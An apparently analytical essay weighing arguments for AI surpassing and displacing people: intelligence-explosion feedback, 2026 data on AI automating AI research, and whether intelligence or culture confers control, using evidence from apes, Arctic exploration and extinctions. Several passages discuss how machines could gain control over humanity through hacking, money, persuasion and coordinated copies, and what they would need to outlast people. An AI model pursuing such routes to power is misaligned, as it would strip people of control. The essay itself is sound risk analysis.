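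The dispute is about the value of *p* and how long it holds. Writers on both sides correctly treat *p* = 1 as the mathematical line between a process that fizzles and one that explodes, but a thousandfold gain takes only twice as long at *p* = 0.9 as at *p* = 1.1. The rows also differ little at the first doubling, which takes only six months longer with the weakest feedback than with the strongest.

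The exponent can also change. Suppose that *p* is 2 until intelligence has grown tenfold and then drops to 0.5, with no sudden fall in the pace of growth. The thousandfold gain then arrives after about four years, much sooner than under steady exponential growth, because the short explosion left the machine improving very quickly. If growth instead hits a hard ceiling at tenfold, the thousandfold gain never arrives. Thorstad expects something like the ceiling, or at least a long flattening.

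### Why growth might slow

Thorstad begins by arguing that a sustained explosion is an extraordinary claim, by which he means one that is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence, and that it therefore needs extraordinary evidence. Showing that an explosion is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, is not enough. This standard seems right for a claim of a thousandfold gain in 18 months, but much less clearly right for the claim that a company will make faster progress once machines do its research, which sounds like an ordinary business forecast.

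He then argues that good ideas become harder to find. Research is often like fishing in a deep pond, where the foolish fish in the shallows are caught first and later ones take hours or weeks. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough labour and capital to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

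Machine researchers might avoid some of this fall in productivity, since one cause is that people struggle to master an ever larger body of knowledge. But Thorstad thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so even a cleverer researcher would have fewer discoveries left to make. Successful AI research, however, would also produce more researchers. Falling productivity per researcher slows progress only if the number and quality of researchers don't grow fast enough to make up for it, and in an intelligence explosion both would grow.

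Bottlenecks are harder to overcome in this way. If an algorithm has ten parts that take equal time, and nine of them become instantaneous, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Better hardware also needs mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* similarly separates the possible feedback loops by whether AI might improve software alone, chip design as well, or chip production too. The software loop doesn't require new factories, but it is limited to the chips that already exist.

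Growth also faces physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Engineers may overcome any one limit, but Thorstad expects growth to slow while they do it.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad reasonably asks what that could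 mean.

Whether growth counts as linear depends on the unit. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, however strong the two players are. A steady gain in points is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of beating any fixed opponent, and both descriptions are equally correct. Thorstad invites his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but it is more useful to ask how much each gain in ability helps with making the next.

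### The replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had tried to answer that question in 2010 with his proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he observed that Turing's design ability exceeded an average human's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while an average human designs nothing of importance.

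Thorstad makes two objections to the Turing example. First, it is a single, very early case, and sceptics can agree that improvements were easy to find in the 1940s. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and it is far from obvious that his first machines could design anything at all. Both objections seem to succeed. The example gives hardly any information about what would happen after twenty rounds of self-improvement.

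Bostrom argued in more detail, and Thorstad responds to each of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. Bostrom suggested that an emulation of a human brain might be easy to speed up once it ran, and that a program might absorb the whole Library of Congress or run on more and better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible ways to improve a system, but points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has gained only a limited amount from it. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever software insight might be all that is missing, or that a system might suddenly improve once it relied mainly on general reasoning. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

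Bostrom argued for *p* = 2 by supposing that a system had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant design effort, as he thought Moore's law and software progress together roughly implied. Exponential growth under constant effort means that recalcitrance has been falling as 1/*I*. When the machine's own effort then rises with *I*, growth becomes hyperbolic. Thorstad replies that design effort in fact grew eighteenfold, and that doubling the transistors does not double the intelligence.

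The eighteenfold figure weakens the case for runaway growth less than Thorstad supposes. Economists measure the effort that goes into each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort that goes into each *unit*. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity about three million times. If a doubling at the end took eighteen times as much effort but added three million times as many units, each unit took far less effort. In the equation above, allowing for the extra effort lowers *p* from 2 to about 1.8, and growth is still explosive. Thorstad's reply therefore depends almost entirely on his other point, that chips are not minds and a chip with twice the transistors does not do twice the research. That is a good point, but it was about machines that did no research, and some machines now do research.

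### The record of 2025 and 2026

The two most discussed measures of AI progress give differently shaped curves. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmark results. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. So progress on this index sped up in 2024 and has been roughly linear since.

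METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Time horizons are growing exponentially, with a doubling time of months, and they plausibly have something to do with intelligence. This growth partly meets Thorstad's challenge, which he made before the measure existed.

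Growth in AI systems' time horizons, the length of task they can manage, doesn't fully answer this view. If a system fails at a fixed rate per step, halving that rate doubles its time horizon, but a system that makes half as many errors isn't obviously twice as intelligent. In May 2026 METR also reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above that length, so this measure can't show whether horizons have begun to grow faster since then.

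Other figures come from the companies themselves, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. The second measure relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. A blog post by the software developer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from about $50 in April to roughly $600 by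 late August.

These numbers measure how much people use the systems, and only indirectly how much faster the research goes, because lines of code and dollars are inputs. A company can also delegate its easiest work first, so the last few percent may take longer than all the rest. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* points out that Anthropic distinguishes between running an experiment that people have defined and deciding which research goals are worth pursuing. The article also reports that Anthropic says it does not yet have a system that can build its successor unaided.

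METR tried to measure the output side with a public contest in which programmers train a small language model as fast as they can. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster, and each further one percent had taken roughly 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly optimized program and up to $10,000 each to spend on improving it, but they contributed little. The contest is a fair illustration of Thorstad's point that ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are used up. However, it covers one very narrow problem, and a large company has many problems that nobody has yet optimized so heavily.

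*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent observers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, have said that AI agents now make real contributions on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an initial burst of progress after automation may be a poor guide to the pace of later progress.

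### How strong the feedback is

Nine economists have tried to work out whether the loop is yet strong enough to sustain itself. In Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed constant. That depends on the product of three quantities:

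- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows;
- how much research effort grows when AI systems become more capable;
- how much more capable the systems become when the algorithms improve.

A product above 1 corresponds to *p* above 1 in the equation for intelligence. Whether the product is above 1 doesn't depend on the unit of capability, because changing the unit raises one of the quantities and lowers another by the same factor. The dispute over linear and exponential measures therefore doesn't affect the answer.

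They use 1 for the first quantity, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the third, based on the relation between computing power and Epoch's index. Nobody has measured the second quantity well, so they calculate how large it must be to reach the threshold. Each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

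Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over those 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would take roughly a tenfold gain, and even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down.

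Cunningham and colleagues rightly call this calculation very rough. They list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 to ten times a year. Chan and colleagues cite work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that puts the first quantity, the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With 1.9 in place of 1, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 8. The generous figure of 9 would just clear that, but the figures from METR's survey still wouldn't. Someone could therefore conclude that an explosion is under way, or that one is impossible, without using an absurd number.

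The middle quantity is probably also rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. They calculate that if the return on research effort stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

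"Nothing else got in the way" is a big assumption, given the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. One is computing power, which researchers need to test ideas. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if the necessary experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it may if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Many algorithmic improvements also seem to help only at large scale, so a new algorithm might not be useful until there are enough chips to run it. A single training run can also take three months or more.

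Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts", because it will help much more with some parts of the work than with others. If training a model involves two necessary processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one, then making that one free only halves the total cost. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can get only twice as good. But a spurt might end after a twofold improvement or a thousandfold one. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

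Experts disagree, partly because they use the same words for different things. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53 percent gave at least even odds to an explosion. The survey defined an explosion as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years, which is much less than Thorstad's sustained growth over orders of magnitude. METR's August 2025 study asked how likely it was that growth in effective computing power would triple in speed by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among practised forecasters. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who have access to more of the evidence but also a greater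 stake.

Recent forecasts have grown bolder. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the United States government's main AI agency until this year, expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast by the AI Futures Project, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", whose title reflects that such dates have moved before.

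### Machines could pass people slowly

Someone alarmed by the Singularity can accept nearly everything Thorstad says about growth. The first premise requires only that machines surpass people in the relevant capacities, not that they do so by a factor of a thousand, in 18 months, or by redesigning themselves. Humans did not need as large a lead over the Neanderthals as they have over mice. In the worked example, a machine that starts level with people and has the weak exponent of 0.5 is still twice as capable after 15 months and ten times as capable after six and a half years. A slower assumed starting pace would lengthen these times. Thorstad's ceiling would protect people only if it lay near the human level, and he gives no reason to think that it does.

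Anyone who rejects the premise itself has to argue that machines will never surpass people, or will not do so by any method now in use. Some philosophers have made the first argument. In the 1960s J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that no machine could match the human mind. More recently, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued that a mind is too complex a system for anyone to model mathematically. These arguments are mostly about what a mind is. A machine may lack something essential to human thought and still be better than people at strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers, which are the capacities that matter for control.

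The doubt about present methods is more current, and Yann LeCun is its best-known advocate. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* noted that he had no part in their September paper. That month, the French outlet Alliancy reported his view that large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, present methods will not produce a machine that surpasses people in general ability, however long current trends continue.

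Some of the evidence fits his view. AI systems learn fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately, as in programming and mathematics. In biology, feedback may have to come from slow, expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up the algorithmic progress that benchmarks measure while remaining poor at major breakthroughs, or at what researchers call taste. A machine could then become superhuman at optimizing code but remain mediocre at running a company or judging people.

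But one can doubt language models without expecting people to stay ahead for good. LeCun objects to a particular method, and a different one might succeed. Narrow progress could also help find that method, since a system that is superb at testing algorithms might discover one that learns from experience as efficiently as people do. His doubt is more a reason to expect the first premise to come true later, and by a less predictable route, than to expect that it never will.

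### The time to notice and correct mistakes

If Thorstad's argument is right, people have more time to learn to manage AI. If progress became ten times faster, AI would advance as much during a three-month safety evaluation as it now does in two and a half years. A law that took two years to pass would be written for machines that were twenty years out of date at today's rate of progress. People normally learn to manage a technology by having accidents with it and correcting the fault, and this works only if the next version isn't already very different from the one that failed.

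Chan and colleagues illustrate why faster progress on defences may not offset faster progress on threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. In purely digital fields such as computer security, defence might keep up with attack. Rapid progress could also put one company or state so far ahead that its rivals could no longer restrain it. The people who would need to notice faults may also no longer be doing the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that fully self-improving systems might raise the risk of people losing control, and that how people secure and monitor them would then matter far more.

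A slow change gives people a chance to do better, though they may waste it. Each new system may be only a little more capable than the last, so no single one seems worth stopping, and people may hand over tasks one by one because each handover is convenient. Vinge's hope that people could influence the Singularity at its start is more realistic over thirty years than over three, provided that someone tries.

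Thorstad accepts that arguments for catastrophe don't need an intelligence explosion, but says that without one they have more to prove. If machines improve gradually, a single one is less likely to gain power over everything else, because rivals and governments have time to respond. If the danger is distant, safety work done now may be useless for the machines that eventually arrive, and later generations may be better placed to do it. The record of 2026 makes that last point less reassuring than it was when he wrote. The point about a single machine is also weaker than it looks, because humans displaced other animals without any one person in charge.

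He makes a stronger point when he says that machines without godlike intelligence would have to overpower humanity by more ordinary means, such as hacking, money, influence over people and access to weapons. Nobody has shown in convincing detail how these would together give machines lasting control, and a machine somewhat cleverer than people might not manage it.

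## The view that intelligence is not what gives control

A machine could be cleverer than anyone alive with far less than a thousandfold gain in intelligence. Some critics of the alarm accept, at least for the sake of argument, that such machines may come, but they reject the second premise, that the capacities in which machines surpass people determine who has control.

People who are alarmed rely to different degrees on the premise that intelligence gives control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records six chains of argument, from four speakers, in which the gap in intelligence is enough by itself to make a machine dangerous. They argue that a far more intelligent being could predict and exploit people, so people could not contest it. In another fourteen chains, from twelve speakers, the machine must also have aims that conflict with human welfare.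 Those speakers still need the premise about control, because a hostile machine would not be a serious threat if it could not get its way.

### Elephants, moths and plants

AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense. The animal kingdom isn't a hierarchy with the most intelligent species at the top, as it ought to be if intelligence generally brought power over other species.

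In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers took this objection further. They reject the idea that more intelligent species "naturally" wipe out less intelligent ones. The usual examples all involve humans, and they know of no others, but they do know of cases of the reverse. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

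According to Richards and colleagues, one species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its climate or habitat. They argue that AI does none of these at present, because people supply its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and its effect on the climate depends on the people who build the data centres.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) adds evidence from the fossil record. The extinction 66 million years ago eliminated about 76 percent of species, and the survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water. Studies of such extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive. Living mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because big brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Horseshoe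 crabs have lasted about 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

But a species can last a long time without having control. Horseshoe crabs have outlived almost all other species, yet their survival on a particular beach may still depend on what people decide to do with it. Klotz chose persistence as his measure because it doesn't favour creatures that think, and he accepts that humans are ecologically dominant. The second-species argument requires only dominance over a few centuries.

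The Devonian example is also only partly reassuring, because plants did great harm to other species without controlling anything, and machines might do great harm without being clever. Richards and colleagues themselves worry more about a flawed and not very intelligent system in charge of nuclear weapons than about a superintelligent one.

Only one part of the objection survives. Humans aside, more intelligence doesn't seem to give a species much power over others. Perhaps intelligence makes little difference until it passes some threshold, or perhaps humans came to dominate because of something else that they have and elephants lack. Comparing elephants with moths can't show which explanation is right, since neither animal is anywhere near the threshold, if there is one.

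### Capability and power

Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Vinge in 1995, later became one of the best-known critics of the idea of superintelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. He also attacked what he calls thinkism, the belief that enough thinking can solve any problem. Reading everything written about a disease is not enough to cure it, because somebody has to run experiments, and cells and patients take time to respond.

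The first argument seems weaker than the second. To gain control, a machine only needs to be better than people at whatever decides a conflict, such as planning, persuasion, engineering and war. It doesn't need to be better at everything, or to have an intelligence that a single number can measure. AI Impacts' calculator has no such control because arithmetic alone decides very little. The thinkism objection is harder for the alarmed to answer, because controlling the world requires acting in it.

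Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the gap between thinking and acting central to their case. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that "slippery concepts" such as superintelligence have confused the debate, and they replace intelligence with capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do on a task, and power is what it is in a position to do to the world.

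A system that could run a bank better than any banker has no power over the bank until somebody gives it access to the accounts. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by the blogger dkalish, describes a diagram by Narayanan and Kapoor that contrasts two causal chains. For people who expect superintelligence, a more capable model is more or less automatically a more powerful one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume this, so for them safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay.

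They also reject the idea that biology fixes what people can do. Human ability comes largely from mastering tools, including AI, so progress in AI can make people more capable too. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to push human abilities to their limit. They replied that a trained team with simple software can predict elections, even though nobody would expect a time traveller from the savanna to do so. They think such a team comes close to the best anyone could do with the available information.

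This led them to a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The part about persuasion now looks doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-persuaded debate champions and had almost three times the effect of professional canvassers on real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't strictly refute the prediction. But persuasion is one of the most direct routes from capability to power, and trained people no longer seem to be near the limit of how persuasive anything can be.

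Capability is distinct from power, so a high test score doesn't by itself imply a takeover. But capability can lead to power, because people grant power to those who are useful. If a company's system can run its accounts better than its staff, the company will want to give it access. The second premise therefore has to be that superior capability tends to turn into power over time. The only large example is the human one, so it matters which capabilities gave humans power.

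### Children, chimpanzees and orangutans

One answer is that people are better at thinking, with more memory, faster learning and longer plans. Another is that people are especially good at learning from each other. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to separate the two by giving the same tests to very young children and apes. The children should do better on every task if the first answer is right, but only on social tasks if the second is, because they haven't yet had time to learn much from other people.

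The battery had sixteen tasks. The physical ones involved space, quantity and cause. Participants had to follow a hidden reward as its container moved, for example, or use a stick to pull in something out of reach. The social ones involved copying a demonstrated solution, understanding and producing gestures, following someone's gaze, and working out what a person had tried and failed to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the battery over several days.

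| Group | Number tested | Age | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in Germany | 105 | about 2.5 years | about 68% | about 74% |
| Chimpanzees in African sanctuaries | 106 | 3 to 21 years | about 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans in an Indonesian centre | 32 | 3 to 10 years | about 59% | 33–36% |

On physical tasks the children and chimpanzees scored about the same. The chimpanzees were better at using the stick and adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before acting. On social tasks the children were right about twice as often as either ape species. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children start with unusual skills for learning what the people around them know, which help them build their other skills, and that people do not simply have more general intelligence.

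The experiment has some weaknesses. A human ran every test, which may have made the social tasks easier for children. A parent also sat with each child, although with instructions not to help. The children had been using language for about a year. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so a tie with toddlers is weak evidence about how the two species compare as adults.

The battery may also be too blunt to detect some differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave it to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did largely as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and apes all get similar scores, equal scores for chimpanzees and children are weaker evidence that the two think equally well about physical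 objects. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that some other studies put children ahead on physical tasks.

Learning from others and thinking for oneself may not be separate abilities. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. In zoos, where both species lived in similar conditions, the Sumatran orangutans were better at solving problems on their own. A species with more chances to learn from others may evolve better minds in general. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two leading explanations for why the human brain roughly tripled in size. Both attribute the growth to social life, one to outwitting rivals and the other to learning from companions.

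The study suggests, with some uncertainty, that the important human ability was learning other people's solutions more than solving problems alone, so it doesn't show that minds are unimportant. A language model may be worse than a chimpanzee at handling sticks, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Knowledge that no one person could invent

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, argue in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that people were able to spread across the world because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. People in the Arctic have to know how to make warm clothes from skins, find seals under the ice, build snow houses and keep a lamp burning on animal fat. No newcomer, however clever, could work all of this out alone in time to survive.

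Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from England in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his two ships near King William Island, and all 129 men still on the expedition died. Inuit had lived around the island for at least 700 years. The sailors were presumably as intelligent as the Inuit and had nearly two years to learn how to live there, but they never did. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He had the local people teach him about skin clothing and dog sleds, and all seven men in his party left the island alive in 1905.

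Boyd, Richerson and Henrich take this to be a natural experiment in what intelligence can do without local knowledge. It isn't a clean experiment, because Amundsen had only six companions to feed, whereas Franklin's crews may have been too large for any hunters to support on that land, however much they knew. But the broad point seems right, since other explorers have starved in places where local families were raising children.

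Accumulation also depends on the number of people. If each pupil has an even chance of fully mastering a difficult technique, the technique will die out half the time when a master has only one pupil. With ten pupils, the chance that none of them masters it is about one in a thousand. Michelle Kline and Boyd studied ten island societies in the Pacific and found in 2010 that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complicated ones. Henrich had earlier used the same idea to explain why people in Tasmania stopped making bone tools and fishing for scale fish after rising seas cut the island off. Critics think changes in climate and diet explain the Tasmanian case better, and the link between population and technology is still disputed.

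### How people displaced other animals

In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans contain about 0.06 billion tonnes of carbon, livestock about 0.1 billion, and wild mammals about 0.007 billion. By that count, people and their farm animals make up about 96 percent of the mammals on Earth by weight. Klotz uses the same research to make people look small, since plants and bacteria outweigh all animals. Both comparisons are accurate, but the one among mammals is better evidence of who decides how land is used.

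Most of this weight is recent. Klotz puts the human population at perhaps a few hundred thousand about 70,000 years ago, when people already had roughly the brains they have now. A person born then and raised today would presumably learn to drive. Individual intelligence has hardly changed since then, so it can't explain how humans went from being a minor part of the landscape to covering it with farms.

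People had a large effect even without farms, however. In 2014 Christopher Sandom and colleagues mapped 177 species of large mammals that died out over roughly the last 130,000 years. They found that the losses matched the spread of humans much more closely than they matched changes in climate. Africa, where big animals had evolved alongside human ancestors, lost relatively few species, while the Americas and Australia lost many. Some researchers still think climate played a larger part, especially in North America, where people arrived at around the same time as the ice age ended.

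New Zealand is a clearer case because the climate went through no such upheaval when the hunters arrived. Polynesian settlers came in the thirteenth century, and the moa, giant flightless birds, had disappeared within about two hundred years. The settlers probably numbered no more than a few thousand for most of that time. Large animals breed slowly, so a small number of hunters can wipe them out by killing slightly more than births replace. The hunters needed boats, fire and a great deal of inherited knowledge, but they did not have to plan the extinction or outnumber the birds.

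The disappearance of the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago is the closest thing to one intelligent species replacing another. Their brains were as large as those of modern humans, and they made complex tools and probably buried some of their dead. People often assume that modern humans were simply cleverer, and there is some evidence for a mental difference. In laboratory experiments, the modern human version of the TKTL1 gene produced more neurons in the developing frontal cortex than the Neanderthal version did, but how much this affected thinking is unknown.

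But researchers can also explain the replacement without assuming a mental difference between Neanderthals and modern humans. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 individuals. Inbreeding, trouble finding mates and chance variation in births and deaths together were enough to wipe out populations of every size they tried within 10,000 years, even without competition from modern humans. In 2017, Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed that if modern humans kept arriving from Africa in larger numbers, they would probably have replaced the Neanderthals even with no advantage.

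Ancient DNA fits the view that Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a Neanderthal from France whose lineage had apparently gone some 50,000 years without exchanging genes with other Neanderthals, even though some lived nearby. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues found that modern humans and Neanderthals interbred for around 7,000 years, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA, so modern humans partly absorbed the Neanderthals rather than only replacing them.

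These models show that population size and connections between groups could have produced the same result, not that cleverness made no difference. Together with the evidence on culture, this makes it hard to maintain that people rule other animals because each person is cleverer. One human alone in a forest has little control over anything. A minimum of individual intelligence still seems necessary, since chimpanzees have traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but build very little on them. People needed minds that could build on what others know, and many such minds in contact with each other for a long time.

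### Machines that copy, multiply and pool

This weakens the second premise less than it may seem to. If individual cleverness doesn't explain human dominance, one very clever machine without allies or tools might be as helpless as Franklin. But machines may have plenty of the things that do seem to explain it.

A human apprentice takes years to learn a craft and may get it wrong, whereas a company can copy a trained model exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. With this kind of copying, every pupil in the example of the master and the pupils would succeed. Richards and colleagues themselves say that digital copying is nearly instantaneous, though they use this to explain why robots lag behind software.

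AI could also have an advantage in numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined that a company could run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. A million copies working around the clock at ten times human speed would put in as many hours as about 42 million people with forty-hour weeks, or slightly more than one percent of the world's workers. At a hundred times human speed, around nine million copies would match all of them. Amodei's range therefore runs from the workforce of a medium-sized country to that of the whole world, and nobody knows which end is more realistic. But the New Zealand settlers numbered only a few thousand, and their knowledge was enough.

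It is less certain that copies of a model would pool what they learn. They start with the same knowledge, but what one copy discovers during a task usually reaches the others only if somebody stores it where they can read it or trains the next version on it. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the speed of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who debated him, asked whether a system might instead carry over what it had learned in fields where data is easy to collect. If it can, machines escape much of Franklin's problem. Even if Narayanan is right, only one copy has to learn each lesson on site, provided that the others then receive it.

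Identical copies also share every blind spot, unlike the members of a human society, so an opponent who finds a trick that works on one copy can use it on all of them. Cumulative culture depends on people trying different things and imitating whatever works, and a million identical minds may try fewer things than a thousand different ones. Varying the copies' instructions or training different models would help, but the more the copies differ, the less obvious it is that they would act together.

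Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger objection, which is that machines do not have their own culture the way the Inuit did. Machines learn from human writing and work in human institutions, and people can use what they discover. If a million copies of an AI find a better way to design chips, the engineers who run them get it too. On this view, AI counts among human abilities, as writing and printing do, so the relevant comparison is between people with AI and AI without people.

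So far, machines have passed on what they learn and used it for the people who run them, and this could continue. But people would not benefit from knowledge that the copies kept to themselves, so the second premise depends partly on the machines' aims. A million copies would be a workforce unless they had some reason to act together against people, in which case they might resemble a rival society. The human record makes it fairly plausible that such a society would end up with most of the control if it learned faster than people and had comparable resources. It gives no support to the idea that a single mind could gain that control by thinking alone.

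### What machines would still need

Copying itself would not give an AI the physical resources it needs. Richards and colleagues list what AI systems would have to run without people before they could survive alone: mining, the metals trade, global shipping, power stations, chip factories, the building of data centres, the laying of internet cables, and the logistics connecting them. They think robotics is progressing far more slowly than AI and will probably continue to, since copying and automated testing speed up software but not machinery. Until all of these industries run by themselves, a superintelligence that killed off humanity would soon lose its electricity. They conclude that it would presumably see this and try to preserve people.

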